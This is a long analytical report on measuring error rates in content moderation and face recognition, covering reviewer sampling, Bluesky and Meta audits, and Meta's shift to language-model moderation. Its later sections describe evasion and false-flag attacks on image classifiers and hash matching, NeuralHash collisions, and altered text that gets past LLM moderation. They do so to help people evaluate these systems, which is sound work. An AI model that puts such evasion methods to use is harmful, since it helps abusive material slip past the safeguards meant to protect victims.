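The ruling lets the lawsuit continue but doesn't establish what happened. At this stage the judge had to assume Osorio's account was true. Kilmer may still win immunity if the evidence shows he did more than the complaint alleges.

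Detroit police arrested Porcha Woodruff, who was eight months pregnant, for a carjacking, partly because of a face match and partly because a witness had picked her photograph from a line-up. Woodruff spent 10 hours in jail. A judge later called the arrest troubling but dismissed her claim against the officer, finding that her lawyer hadn't shown a lack of probable cause (Insurance Journal's *Judge Dismisses Lawsuit Against Detroit Officer in Facial Recognition Arrest* (2025)). The ACLU (2024) had argued in a brief in the case that an identification based solely on a face search is inherently suggestive.

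Together, the two cases create an awkward incentive. An officer who relies on a match alone, and hides it, may have to pay damages, while one who adds a line-up has a stronger defence even if the line-up adds almost no evidence. It would do more for the suspect to require police to disclose in the warrant application the face search, the quality of the picture, and any sign that the person was elsewhere. The judge could then ask for a time card before signing the warrant.

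## Measuring the errors of reviewers and of the whole system

A company can tell the police that 94% of similar flags were correct only if it has measured how often its reviewers err. The invented platform's error rates are assumed, but a real operator has to estimate its own. Its ordinary review logs won't help much, because they record what reviewers decided but not whether they were right.

### What to sample

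TSPA's *Content Moderation Quality Assurance*, a guide from a professional association for trust and safety staff, describes two basic methods of measuring reviewers' errors. An operator can have someone review a random sample of past decisions again. It can also add items with known answers, called seeded items, to the normal queue and see how reviewers handle them.

Seeded items measure a reviewer's recall and false-positive rate directly, and the operator can include rare violations that a random sample would hardly ever contain. But the results apply only to items like the ones chosen, and old examples may not resemble what reviewers see now. Reviewers must also not recognise the seeds, which is hard to ensure when they normally look at a user's history. A reviewer who gets four seeded targets a shift needs 25 shifts to see 100, and if they catch 90 of those, their true recall could still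 be anywhere from about 82% to 95%. Seeds are therefore better for comparing groups, such as an office that missed a training update with one that received it, than for assessing individual reviewers.

In a blind second review, people who don't know the first verdict recheck a random sample of confirmed flags. This estimates precision after review, the share of confirmed flags that are correct, as long as the second reviewers don't make the same mistakes as the first. Checking a sample of rejected flags helps estimate how many real targets reviewers dismissed, and checking a sample of unflagged items helps estimate how many the detector missed.

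The next table applies these three samples to one day on the platform, where a single reviewer decides each flag. It assumes that each item takes a minute and that the people who check the samples make no mistakes.

| Sample | Items checked | Errors found | Estimated errors that day (95% range) | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confirmed flags | 1,000 of 13,095 | 381 harmless items | 4,990 (4,600 to 5,390) | 17 |
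| Rejected flags | 2,000 of 95,805 | 19 targets | 910 (550 to 1,420) | 33 |
| Unflagged items | 100,000 of 9,891,100 | 10 targets | 990 (470 to 1,820) | 1,667 |

The samples together give an estimated end-to-end recall of 81%, plus or minus about six percentage points. An operator that can do only some of this work should start with the first two samples, which take a total of 50 hours. But those two can't show whether the detector is failing. If the detector's recall dropped from 90% to 45%, reviewers would receive fewer correct flags, but their own recall could look as good as before.

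Some mistakes don't appear in any of these samples. TSPA lists "technical errors", in which the reviewer decides correctly but the software then does something else, as in Discord's bans. A second reviewer would agree with the first and miss the error. To catch these errors, the operator has to check whether the software carried out a sample of decisions, for example whether the post is back or the account works.

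### Estimating how many targets the detector missed

The unflagged sample takes so much work to review because targets are so rare in it. It contains ten targets in 100,000 items, a rate of 1 in 10,000. At that rate, the 9,891,100 items left unflagged each day include about 990 missed targets. The detector correctly flags 9,000, so its estimated recall is 9,000 ÷ 9,990, or about 90%.

The uncertainty comes from having found only ten missed targets, not from the sample size of 100,000. Finding ten would still be reasonably likely if the true average for a sample of this size were as low as 4.8 or as high as 18.4. The lower limit corresponds to 470 missed targets a day and a recall of 95%, and the upper limit to 1,820 missed targets a day and a recall of 83%.

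A smaller sample can mislead the operator. A sample of 10,000 unflagged items would contain no targets 36% of the time, but finding none is compatible with a rate of up to about 3 in 10,000. This "rule of three" works for any large sample with no hits. At that upper limit, the detector would miss nearly 3,000 targets a day and have a recall of only 75%, yet a manager might conclude from the sample that it misses nothing.

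Mistakes by the people checking the sample can distort the estimated recall more than chance does. If they wrongly mark just one harmless item in 1,000 as a target, they will report about 110 targets instead of ten, and the estimated recall will fall from 90% to 45%. Correcting this takes little work, since a second and third person need to check only the 110 marked items. Missed targets are harder to notice. People often overlook very rare targets, and if the checkers miss 30% of them, the estimated number of targets will be 30% too low. Adding known targets to the sample would reveal this, and the operator could correct the estimate by dividing it by the share of known targets the checkers caught.

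The operator can also spread the work over a month. Checking 3,333 items a day for 30 days takes about 56 hours daily and gives an equally precise estimate of the month's average, though a bad week wouldn't be visible in that average. It also helps to sample more heavily just below the threshold, where missed targets are likely to be concentrated. The operator must then weight the results by the size of each group, or it will greatly overestimate the total number of missed targets.

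### Why successful appeals are a poor measure

TSPA warns that appealed decisions often differ from the rest, so appeals can be a misleading measure of overall errors, as the platform's numbers show. Appeals do show which decisions people care about, and using them as an audit takes little extra work because users pick out the suspected mistakes and someone has to review them anyway.

Reviewers there wrongly confirm 4,995 flags a day and correctly confirm 8,100. Suppose, as before, that people appeal 10% of the wrong decisions and 2% of the right ones, and that the platform decides every appeal correctly. It then receives about 660 appeals and reverses 500 decisions. The platform could report that it reversed only 3.8% of its restrictions, and a critic could report that 75% of appeals succeeded, but the actual share of wrong restrictions is 38%.

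The reversal rate also falls when the appeal process gets worse. If the platform hid the form so well that only 5% of wrongly restricted people found it, the rate would fall to 1.9% even if reviewers' decisions were no better. Appeals are also almost no help in measuring missed targets, since the person who posted an abuse image won't complain that it is still up.

Some wrong decisions are never counted. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* says people can appeal "unless there are extreme safety concerns", which may exclude some of the most serious accusations. In the first half of 2026, Repro Uncensored, a group that records digital censorship, collected 296 cases in which users said they had appealed. It could document a reply in only 98, according to Infobae's *Empleados de Meta advierten que la IA borra publicaciones por error* (2026), and doesn't know whether a person wrote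 any of those replies.

### How often people accept a false face match

The study by Edakoth and colleagues, funded by the US Department of Homeland Security, measured how well reviewers catch the mistakes that face recognition software actually makes. The researchers ran four commercial algorithms on passport-style photographs of about 2,100 people, comparing nearly nine million pairs. They looked for pairs of different people that the software would accept as the same person.

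They sorted these false matches into three groups by how strict a threshold each pair would pass. A threshold's false match rate is the share of comparisons between different people that it wrongly accepts. The loosest group contained pairs that would pass at a rate of 1 in 1,000 but not 1 in 10,000, and the strictest contained pairs that would pass at 1 in 100,000 but not 1 in 1,000,000. For each algorithm, the researchers took the three highest-scoring false matches from each group and added three true matches.

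Each of the 801 untrained volunteers used a tablet to judge the 12 pairs from one algorithm. They had no time limit, though most finished within ten minutes. They rated each pair on a seven-point scale from certainly different to certainly the same, and the researchers counted "not sure" as "different".

| False match rate of the threshold | False matches that volunteers accepted | Sensitivity (d′) |
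|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 8.5% | 1.81 |
| 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000 | about 10% | 1.70 |
| 1 in 100,000 to 1 in a million | 21% | 1.24 |

The middle acceptance rate follows from the published d′. Volunteers caught 91.5% of the false matches at the loosest level and 79% at the strictest, a drop of 12.5 percentage points. The share they wrongly accepted more than doubled, from 8.5% to 21%, but the paper's discussion overstates the loss by describing it as detection dropping by more than half. Volunteers also recognised only 67% of the true matches, so a force that acted only on alerts such reviewers confirmed would lose a third of the correct alerts of this difficulty.

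The algorithms had similar accuracy, but people found some algorithms' false matches harder to detect than others'. At the strictest level, volunteers accepted about 17% of the false matches from two algorithms, 24% from the third and 29% from the fourth, as calculated from the published d′ and criterion values. The researchers suggest that buyers consider this difference when choosing software. That makes sense in principle, but each percentage comes from only three pairs of faces. Although 200 people judged each pair, making the results for those pairs precise, one pair of unusually similar faces could still account for the gap between two algorithms.

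The error rates are probably too high because the researchers deliberately chose the most similar faces in each group. The typical false match at the same threshold should be easier to catch. However, three other differences would make reviewers in the street do worse than the volunteers. Nine of the 12 pairs showed different people, which may have encouraged volunteers to answer "different", whereas almost every alert in London is correct. The photographs were sharp and evenly lit, and volunteers saw no machine score or label that could push them towards accepting a match.

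Training might make up for some of this. In *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software*, White, Dunn and colleagues (2015) tested people on lists of candidates that software had selected from a large database of passport photographs. Untrained students made errors on more than half of the lists for adult faces. Australian passport officers who used the system in their daily work did no better, but specialist facial examiners beat both groups by about 20 percentage points. Picking a face from a list is harder than judging one pair, so these error rates can't be compared with the volunteers' 21%. But since the passport officers did no better than students, a police force can't assume that officers become good at checking alerts by checking many of them, and it should test them with seeded pairs.

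### When error rates can't be multiplied

An operator can multiply the error rates of the detector and the reviewers only if it measured the reviewers' rate on items the detector flagged, as assumed for the platform's 5%. A reviewer error rate measured on randomly chosen items can be far too low.

Suppose 1% of the platform's harmless pictures closely resemble abuse images. The detector flags half of these look-alikes and 0.5% of the other harmless pictures, or about 1% overall. Reviewers wrongly confirm 20% of the look-alikes and 0.5% of the rest. A test on randomly chosen harmless pictures would find that reviewers wrongly confirm 0.7% of them. Multiplying that by the share of harmless pictures the detector flags predicts about 690 wrong confirmations a day. The real number would be about 10,200, because look-alikes make up about half of the wrongly flagged pictures, compared with 1% of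 the pictures in the test.

The face study shows the same effect with measured rates. The next table follows 10 million comparisons between different people. The study didn't test the most similar pairs, those that would pass a threshold with a false match rate of one in a million, so the table assumes that volunteers would accept 21% of them.

| Software's false match rate | False matches sent to reviewers | Accepted, if reviewers always erred on 8.5% | Accepted, at the measured rates |
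|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 10,000 | 850 | about 880 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1,000 | 85 | about 115 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 100 | 8.5 | about 21 |

An agency that tested its reviewers at the loosest threshold and then tightened it would get more than twice as many errors as it expected. Tightening the threshold would still be right, since 21 false matches are far better than 880, but the improvement would come from the software rather than the reviewers.

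London's cameras operate at a much stricter threshold than any tested in the study. They compared about 3.1 million faces with a watchlist of roughly 17,000 people, which is more than 50 billion comparisons, and produced ten false alerts, or about one per five billion comparisons. Edakoth and colleagues expect reviewers to do worse as thresholds get stricter, but they had too few faces to test beyond one false match in a million comparisons. The Metropolitan Police could test this by keeping its false alerts, mixing them with correct ones and showing them to officers who haven't seen them before.

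### Two audits of Bluesky

Outsiders can rarely take the samples described above, because platforms keep their decisions private. Bluesky, a social network with nearly 40 million users, is an exception. It publishes a stream of all its posts, along with all the labels its moderation service applies, such as "porn", "rude" or "threat". Depending on the label and the user's settings, the app hides the post, shows a warning or displays the label.

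Singh, Jarollahi and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Bluesky Content Moderation Service*, analysed 10.6 million of the labels from 2025. They sampled 1,000 labelled posts, about 111 for each of nine labels. Two of the researchers judged whether each post broke Bluesky's rules, and a third settled disagreements. Their final judgments agreed with Bluesky's on 83.7% of the posts. The table shows six of the nine labels.

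| Label | Who mostly applies it | Median delay | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Porn | Software | 5.5 seconds | 100% |
| Sexual | Software | 6.2 seconds | 86% |
| Graphic media | Software | 4.9 seconds | 80% |
| Threat | People | 10.8 days | 89% |
| Intolerant | People | 13.0 days | 67% |
| Rude | People | 8.4 days | 51% |

Nearly all of the rude posts were replies, and the researchers judged each one without seeing what it replied to. A moderator who had read the whole thread might have had a good reason for the label, so this result doesn't show that Bluesky's moderators are wrong about half of the rude posts. Across all labels, the researchers agreed with Bluesky on 91% of posts that started a thread but only 72% of replies.

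The overall precision also depends on the mix of labels. The sample weighted every label equally, so "rude" counted as much as "porn", although Bluesky applied the porn label 33 times as often. Weighting each label's precision by its volume raises the total from 84% to about 95%. Both figures are correct, but the 95% describes the typical labelled post, while the 84% gives more weight to the difficult categories.

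To find harmful posts that Bluesky had missed, the researchers drew another 1,000 posts at random from the whole network. They judged 27 to be harmful, and Bluesky had labelled six of those, for a recall of 22%. All six were among the ten posts in categories that software handles, and Bluesky had labelled none of the 17 in categories that people handle. One would expect this if moderators mostly see posts that users report. "Harmful" here includes crude insults and unlabelled nudity, so the 21 missed posts were not all dangerous.

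With only 27 harmful posts in the sample, the true recall could be anywhere from about 9% to 42%. *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (Majumdar, Paul and colleagues, 2026), a related study by some of the same researchers, found that Bluesky's recall was 12% on 1,000 random posts. The difference between that and the 22% estimate amounts to about three posts. Both results indicate that Bluesky misses most of what its own rules cover, but neither is precise enough to track whether it improves from one year to the next.

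The teams also searched specifically for missed posts. Majumdar and colleagues took 1,000 unlabelled posts that closely resembled labelled ones and judged 34.6% of them harmful. Selecting posts by resemblance is an efficient way to collect misses and find out why they happened, but the percentage does not estimate how much Bluesky misses overall. Singh and colleagues examined why 36 images were missed. In 22 cases the classifier's score had fallen just short of the threshold, and in the other 14 Bluesky had no rule for what the classifier had detected. Lowering the threshold might fix the first problem but would not fix the second.

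Newer models miss fewer harmful posts but raise more wrong flags. When Majumdar and colleagues gave Google's Gemini 3.5 the full Bluesky policy, it found 67% of the harmful posts in the random sample, and 55% of its flags were right, or about 18 correct flags and 15 wrong ones per 1,000 posts. Bluesky's own system raised a handful of flags in the sample, all correct. At about 3.7 million posts a day, Gemini would wrongly flag about 55,000 daily, so reviewers would need to check its flags, or the penalty would need to be milder, such as a warning label.

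### The error rates that platforms publish

The EU's Digital Services Act requires platforms to publish "indicators of the accuracy and the possible rate of error" of the automated tools they use for moderation. The largest platforms must do so twice a year and break the indicators down by official EU language. Platforms must also report how many complaints they received and how many decisions they reversed.

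These figures are hard to use. The Act doesn't define an error or say how to draw the sample, so one platform can count only reversed decisions while another labels a random sample. The second may look worse because it measured properly. The required rate covers automated tools, not human reviewers or the two together, and platforms don't have to estimate how much they miss. Platforms must also send the reasons for each moderation decision to a public database, but Singh and colleagues cite several studies that found the entries incomplete. The database also records only what platforms did, so no one can calculate an error rate from it without checking the posts. The language breakdown is the most valuable part, because a detector can work well in English and badly in Hungarian.

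Meta publishes something closer to an audit. According to its *precision metric* page, people label samples of the company's enforcement actions, sometimes with a second reviewer and a third to break ties, and Meta calculates a 95% range. According to *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025), more than 90% of removals on Facebook and more than 87% on Instagram were correct. For the first half of 2026, the *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) gives about 91% for Facebook and 92% for Instagram.

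The company also presents the 2025 result as a share of all content, saying that it removed less than 0.1% by mistake. As with the police's false alerts per face scanned, the denominator includes a vast number of items that nobody had any reason to act on. In a quarter with 100 billion posts, an error rate of 0.1% would mean 100 million mistaken removals.

Precision can rise simply because a platform removes less. Social Media Today's *Meta Outlines Latest Data on Content Removals and Fake Accounts* makes this objection, noting that Meta's systems had also become less likely to find bullying before users reported it. Meta would have to publish recall alongside precision to answer the objection. It does publish "prevalence", which in its reports means the share of content views that went to violating material. But readers can't calculate recall from prevalence and the number of removals, because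 prevalence counts views of content that stayed up rather than pieces of content.

Even prevalence depends on who labels the sample. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) attributes a rise of about half in the measured prevalence of adult nudity on Instagram, from 0.06–0.07% to 0.09–0.11%, to a change in how Meta trains reviewers. Having the newly trained reviewers relabel an old sample would help separate a change in their standards from a change in the content. Meta has also begun using AI to measure prevalence. If similar models moderate the posts and label the sample, violations that they all miss will also be left out of the prevalence figures.

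### Does Meta's AI make fewer mistakes than people?

Meta is replacing many of its reviewers with large language models. In March 2026 it announced that it would rely less on outside moderation companies, RTÉ reported. By then, language models had taken over about half of the review requests that people used to handle, and Meta plans to raise the share above 90% for some kinds of content by the end of 2026, according to a Financial Times report summarised in The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast*. The company says its tests show the new models making 13% fewer mistakes than human reviewers and catching 10% more violations.

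Employees dispute that the models are ready. They told The Guardian in November 2026 that some moderation teams had shrunk to a half or a third of their former size. They said the models often misread context, particularly outside English, and that people whose posts or accounts disappear can hardly reach anyone able to restore them. Repro Uncensored counted 514 incidents on Meta's platforms in the first half of 2026, compared with 210 in all of 2025. As Infobae cautions, these cases don't prove that each decision was wrong or that AI made it. The count may also have risen because more people heard of the group and reported their cases.

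Meta and its employees could both be right. Suppose reviewers make 900 decisions in widely used languages and 100 in smaller ones, and err on 5% of each, for a total of 50 mistakes. A model that errs on 3.5% of the first group and 12% of the second would make 43.5 mistakes, or 13% fewer. The overall error rate would fall, as Meta says, but mistakes affecting people who write in the smaller languages would rise from 5 to 12.

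Meta's own examples suggest that results vary a lot. *Transforming content enforcement with AI* reports that the company's systems caught more than twice as many cases of adult sexual solicitation as people did and made over 60% fewer mistakes. If that result is part of the 13% average, the models must do considerably worse than average on something else, where they may be less accurate than people.

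The 13% figure also doesn't account for how many decisions the models make or how serious their mistakes are. If they make 20% more decisions than the people they replace, the total number of mistakes rises by about 4% even at the lower rate. Wrongly hiding a joke and wrongly banning someone for child abuse may each count as one mistake. A model can also repeat the same mistake across millions of posts before anyone notices. In late 2025, a bug more than doubled Meta's false positives for what the company called a very brief period. A test run entirely before or after such a bug would miss the kind of failure that matters most in an automated system.

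The published accounts of Meta's comparison also leave out how it judged a decision to be mistaken, which languages it tested, and whether the reviewers had enough time and context. Heise's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers* reports that the models learned partly from past human decisions on appeals. If similar decisions also served as the correct answers in the test, a model could score well by copying the reviewers' habits, including their bad ones. Even a model that is more accurate than a reviewer across all posts might be a worse check on the detector, because it could repeat the detector's mistakes where a person would not.

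A fair test would give the same random sample of posts, with the same context, to the models and to reviewers working under normal conditions. Experts would then grade the decisions without knowing whether a model or a reviewer made each one. The sample should include flagged and unflagged posts, and Meta should publish wrongful removals and missed violations separately for each language and type of violation. If reviewers err on 10% of decisions and the models on 8.7%, detecting the difference reliably takes about 7,900 decisions from each, assuming they judge separate samples. Each language would need that many decisions. Using the same posts for both would reduce the number. Meta already labels samples to calculate its precision, so it could start by publishing those results by language and by whether a person or a model made the decision.

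## Interpreting attack tests that leave out the reviewer

The error rates given so far come from ordinary material, but some people try to fool detectors. Security researchers study this by altering items and counting how often the detector misclassifies them. Many of these tests leave out the human reviewer, so the results describe only the detector and not the protection the whole system gives.

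An evasion attack alters real targets so that the detector misses them. A false-flag attack makes harmless items trigger flags, to harm someone or to fill the review queue. Reviewers can reject a false flag, but they never see a target the detector missed, so review helps much more against false-flag attacks than against evasion.

### What a machine-only test measures

For *Old Tricks, New Models* (Alecci, Marchiori and colleagues, 2026), researchers tested three commercial services that screen images, run by Amazon, Google and OpenAI. They applied seven simple edits to harmful images and sent the services about 600,000 queries. Their measure was the attack success rate:

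attack success rate = flagged images that pass after the edit ÷ all images flagged before the edit

The denominator contains only images that the service flagged in their original form, so the rate is not the share of all harmful images that get through. An operator can convert it:

recall after the edit = recall before the edit × (1 − attack success rate)

The true recall may be slightly higher, because an edit can also make a service flag an image it had missed. The next table applies this to one of the edits on 1,000 pornographic images.

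| Service | Flagged before the edit | Share of these that then passed | Still flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 962 | 44% | 539 |
| Google | 985 | 6% | 923 |
| OpenAI | 912 | 8% | 838 |

A single rate can't describe how well a service resists attack, because the results varied with both the edit and the type of image. Two edits other than the one in the table got no more than about 4% of flagged images past any of the services. The edit in the table got 8% of the pornographic images past OpenAI's service, but 35% of the flagged images in a mixed set of sexual, violent and self-harm pictures.

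This test covers nearly the whole system for a small website that employs no reviewers and removes whatever the service flags. Alecci and colleagues point out that OpenAI's service is free and so attracts developers who have no moderation staff. For a larger operator, the test leaves out much of the system.

The test leaves out what the operator does with doubtful cases. The researchers counted an image as flagged by Google only if the service gave it one of its top two likelihood levels. They counted the attack as successful if the image dropped to a lower level, although an operator with reviewers could send them those images too.

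A machine-only test can also overstate or understate the danger, depending on what the attacker knows. The researchers saw the verdict on every query, whereas someone who has to upload a picture to find out whether an edit works risks losing the account each time. But the researchers' edits were crude and used no knowledge of the services, and a skilled attacker could do better. Abelson and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers designed nearly invisible image changes to defeat perceptual hashes and found a working change for 99.9% of the images.

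These tests also leave out account history. Suppose an account on the invented platform uploads ten altered targets, each with a 45% chance of being flagged and, if flagged, a 90% chance of being confirmed by a reviewer. If the ten outcomes are independent, the chance that reviewers confirm none of them is (1 − 0.405)^10, or about 0.6%. An operator that examines the whole account after one confirmed flag would therefore catch nearly every such account, even though its detector misses more than half of the images. But the outcomes probably aren't independent, because an edit that evades the detector on one image tends to work on similar ones. In that case, many more accounts would escape.

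### When altered targets get past the detector

With a single reviewer per flag, the platform's end-to-end recall is 81%. Suppose evasion cuts the detector's recall from 90% to 45%. The detector now flags 4,500 of the day's 10,000 targets, reviewers confirm 4,050 of those, and end-to-end recall falls to 40.5%. Perfect reviewers could raise it only to 45%, because they would never see the other 5,500 targets.

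Reviewers also receive targets through user reports. If users report 30% of the missed targets, the same reviewers receive another 1,650 and confirm 1,485 of them, which raises the total to 5,535, or about 55%. Users would also have reported some of the targets that the detector missed before the attack, which raises the pre-attack figure from 81% to 83.7%. The attack therefore reduces the share of targets the whole system catches by about 28 percentage points, while a machine-only test would show a drop of 45.

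This calculation assumes that distributors alter every target and that users report altered items as readily as others. It also assumes that reviewers judge altered items as accurately as ordinary ones and reach every flag and report within 24 hours. The next table varies only the share of missed targets that users report in time.

| Missed targets that users report in time | Extra targets confirmed | All targets confirmed, of 10,000 |
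|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 4,050 |
| 10% | 495 | 4,545 |
| 30% | 1,485 | 5,535 |
| 50% | 2,475 | 6,525 |

Zero is realistic for private cloud storage, where only the owner sees the pictures, and for closed groups whose members all want the material. Even on a public network, 30% may be optimistic, judging by the harmful posts that Bluesky's moderators missed.

Reports also take time to review. If nine in ten are wrong, the 1,650 correct reports arrive among 16,500, which take 275 hours a day to review. Reviewers would wrongly confirm about 740 more harmless items. Finding 1,485 targets is worth the added time and errors if the targets are serious, but not if they are spam.

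Evasion also makes the reviewers' work harder. The detector still raises 99,900 wrong flags a day but only half as many correct ones as before, so flag precision falls from 8.3% to 4.3%. Precision after review falls from 62% to 45%, although neither the detector nor the reviewers make more mistakes on harmless items. If the rarity of targets also led reviewers to miss 30% of them instead of 10%, end-to-end recall without user reports would be 31.5%.

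One response is to loosen the detector until it catches altered images again. In discussing the experiment on perceptual hashes, Abelson and colleagues report that avoiding these misses would raise the number of flagged images by orders of magnitude and make manual review infeasible. Even a tenfold rise would require the platform to have about 3,000 reviewers on duty instead of 303.

Alecci and colleagues recommend combining several signals and escalating uncertain or high-risk cases to further automated checks or to people. This works if an edited picture gets an uncertain score. If the edit makes the detector classify the picture as harmless with high confidence, the picture isn't escalated. It can then reach a reviewer only through a route that doesn't depend on the detector's score, such as a user report, a random sample or suspicious behaviour by the account.

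### When harmless items trigger flags

Now suppose someone uploads 100,000 crafted harmless items in a day and the detector flags all of them. In a machine-only test, the attack would succeed completely. If reviewers err on 5% of harmless flags, they wrongly confirm 5,000 of these items, about as many wrongful confirmations as the platform makes on an ordinary day. The queue nearly doubles, from 108,900 flags to 208,900.

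The 5% assumption is the one most worth varying, because it comes from ordinary flags and crafted items might be much easier or harder to judge.

| Reviewers' error rate on crafted items | Wrongful confirmations | Extra hours of review |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% (obviously harmless) | 100 | 1,667 |
| 5% (like ordinary flags) | 5,000 | 1,667 |
| 20% (close to real targets) | 20,000 | 1,667 |

The last column doesn't change, because reviewers have to look at the items however easy they are. The platform's 303 reviewers can handle about 109,000 flags a day, or 52% of the flooded queue. If they review a random selection, they confirm about 4,230 of the day's 10,000 targets. End-to-end recall falls to 42%, nearly as low as under the evasion attack, although the targets are unaltered and the detector's recall is still 90%.

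The attacker's intention is therefore a poor guide to what an evaluation should measure. If a test counted only wrongly accused people, the attack with obviously harmless items would look like a failure, because it produces just 100 wrongful confirmations. But its main harm is to the children in the abuse images that reviewers didn't reach in time.

An operator can reduce reviewers' work by grouping similar items. Abelson and colleagues note that a company scanning on its own servers can compare material across many accounts at once, which software on a single phone can't do. If the 100,000 crafted items fell into 1,000 groups of near-copies, reviewers could check three from each group in 50 hours instead of checking every item in 1,667 hours. But they might then dismiss a real target along with a group of crafted items it closely resembles.

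The harm to innocent people also depends on whether review comes before or after the restriction. If the platform blocks first, it imposes 100,000 restrictions at once, and the number of flags delays the reviewers who would lift them. If the attacker had sent the items to other people, those people would be locked out. An operator that normally blocks first could switch to a milder measure for any group of flags that grows suspiciously fast.

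Within 48 hours of the publication of the code for NeuralHash, the hash in Apple's abandoned design, anonymous people had made harmless pictures with the same hash as other pictures and released software for making more. This proved that the hash could not withstand deliberate attack, but not that Apple would report innocent people, because a false report also depended on the 30-match threshold, the second hash and the reviewer. Flooding the reviewer with harmless pictures would have been easier than causing a false report, since it didn't require the reviewer to make a mistake, but the pictures would still have had to match on the second hash.

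Abelson and colleagues consider these checks inadequate, partly because a government could press Apple to lower the threshold or search for other kinds of images. This objection concerns how durable the safeguards were, which no attack test could settle, with or without a reviewer.

Reviewers are little help when an attacker plants genuine abuse images. According to Abelson and colleagues, people already harass journalists by sending them such images and then reporting the journalists to the authorities. A reviewer who confirms the flag is right about the picture, but the journalist is innocent. The evidence that could protect the journalist is not in the picture. It might be that a stranger sent the file unrequested and the journalist never opened it. A test of this attack has to count the people wrongly accused, because the detector and the reviewer are both correct by the usual measures.

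### What changed when researchers added people

Most experiments that add people to evasion tests use them to represent the audience, not reviewers. This makes sense, since the audience sees the items that get past the detector. An altered threat that no one can understand does little harm, and a fake bank page that looks wrong steals fewer passwords.

For *How do humans perceive adversarial text?* (2023), Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy recruited 378 people to judge short film and service reviews. The researchers used nine published methods of changing words to make a model misclassify positive reviews as negative, or the reverse, and a model had misclassified every altered review in the study. Each participant first saw five altered and five original reviews, and judged whether each was positive or negative and whether a person had written it or a computer had altered it.

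| | Original reviews | Altered reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Read with the intended meaning | 89% | 72% |
| Suspected of alteration | 21% | 60% |

Dyrmishi and colleagues concluded that attacks succeed less often in practice than in machine-only tests. If people's judgments of meaning and suspicion were independent, about 29% of the altered reviews would have kept their meaning without raising suspicion (0.72 × 0.40), compared with the 100% that fooled the model. But people also misread or suspected some of the original reviews, and only about 70% of the originals would pass the same test. Against that baseline, the alterations reduced the share that passed by about three-fifths, rather than the 71% implied by a baseline of 100%.

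Results also varied widely by method. With the least damaging method, people read 88% of the altered reviews as intended, about the same as the originals. With the two most damaging, the figure was 55%, little better than guessing. An attacker would choose the least damaging method, so the average across all nine understates the risk.

The consequences of the suspicion also matter. Someone who suspects that an email is a scam can delete it, but a strangely worded threat may still frighten the person who receives it, and a moderator should remove it whether or not a computer changed the words. So the 72% is the more useful figure for moderation, but it comes from reviews of films and services and is only a rough guide to how well threats or hate speech survive alteration.

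Participants knew that computers had altered some of the texts, and half of the first ones they saw were altered. Readers who aren't looking for alterations would probably notice fewer. Earlier evidence was even more limited. Of the 15 attack papers that Dyrmishi and colleagues compared, three used no human judges and eight used between two and six.

A year later, *Are Adversarial Phishing Webpages a Threat in Reality?* (Yuan, Hao and colleagues, 2024) reported a less comforting result. Phishing pages imitate a company's website to steal passwords or card numbers. The researchers built a detector that caught 98% of ordinary phishing pages and wrongly flagged 4% of legitimate ones. They then altered phishing pages in four ways and kept those that got past the detector. They also used real phishing pages that had evaded a security company's product in July 2022.

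The 470 participants, all in the United States, each judged screenshots of 15 pages. Half saw a mix of legitimate pages and ordinary phishing pages, and the others saw legitimate pages and altered phishing pages.

| Phishing page | People who recognised it | People it fooled |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 51% | 49% |
| Altered with spelling mistakes | 85% | 15% |
| Altered in one of three other ways | 50–56% | 44–50% |
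| Real page that evaded a detector | 63% | 37% |

Judged only by whether they got past the detector, the four laboratory alterations were equally effective, since every page shown had passed it. Testing with people showed that one alteration made pages much less convincing, while the other three did not make them any less convincing. An ordinary phishing page had a 2% chance of passing the detector and then fooled about half of the participants, so it succeeded about 1% of the time. The altered pages that passed succeeded between 15% and 50% of the time.

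Participants knew the study was about phishing, so people busy paying a bill would probably do worse. Yuan and colleagues call their figures an upper bound for this reason. People also did slightly worse on brands whose websites they visited often, which the researchers attribute to overconfidence.

Participants who recognised an altered page as fake rarely mentioned the alteration, unless it was a spelling mistake. For pages with a changed background, only three of the 89 comments that the researchers analysed mentioned the background. Other participants noticed that a page asked for a login where the real company wouldn't. Because participants used different clues from the detector, altering a page to fool the detector didn't necessarily fool them. This is the best argument for making it easy for users to report pages, since a second detector might rely on the same clues as the first.

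Newer work further weakens the reassuring conclusion of 2023. *What the Eyes See, the LLMs Miss* (2026) found that people recognised several kinds of altered text more than 80% of the time, while automated moderation rarely flagged them. Text that people can read but detectors can't is the worst case for an operator that relies on flags. However, a reader who can decipher a disguised insult may well notice that someone disguised it, and can report it.

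*Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025) describes a survey in which 330 people each looked at 50 pictures and said whether someone had altered them. The survey was meant to relate the mathematical size of an alteration to what people can see. It helps check claims that an alteration is invisible, but a reviewer has to decide whether a picture breaks the rules. A reviewer can do that correctly without noticing an alteration, and can still misjudge the picture after noticing one.

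The 2026 test of commercial image services had no human participants. Alecci and colleagues write that people could still recognise the edited images, but they based this on a formula that compares the structure of two pictures. In one part of the study, which set no limit on how badly an edit could damage the picture, two kinds of edit got more than 99% of the flagged pornographic images past OpenAI's service at some strength. Some of those images may have been unrecognisable, and showing a few hundred of them to volunteers would reveal how many.

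Adding human reviewers sharply reduced the apparent success of some attacks and hardly changed that of others, so no standard discount can correct a machine-only result, and tests have to include the reviewers.

### Privacy tools tested only against software

The same gap appears in tests of tools that alter a photograph to stop face recognition software from matching it. A developer who tests such a tool only against software can show that the software fails, but not that a police officer or a stalker looking at the photograph would also fail to identify the person.

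Many people want their friends to still recognise them in pictures, so a tool that alters the pictures to block face recognition software must leave the face recognisable to people. Such a tool can protect against a company that collects millions of faces automatically, because nobody will look at each one. It offers little protection against someone who already suspects who is in the picture. An alteration that affected only software would not have changed what the Fargo detective saw when he looked at Angela Lipps's social media pictures.

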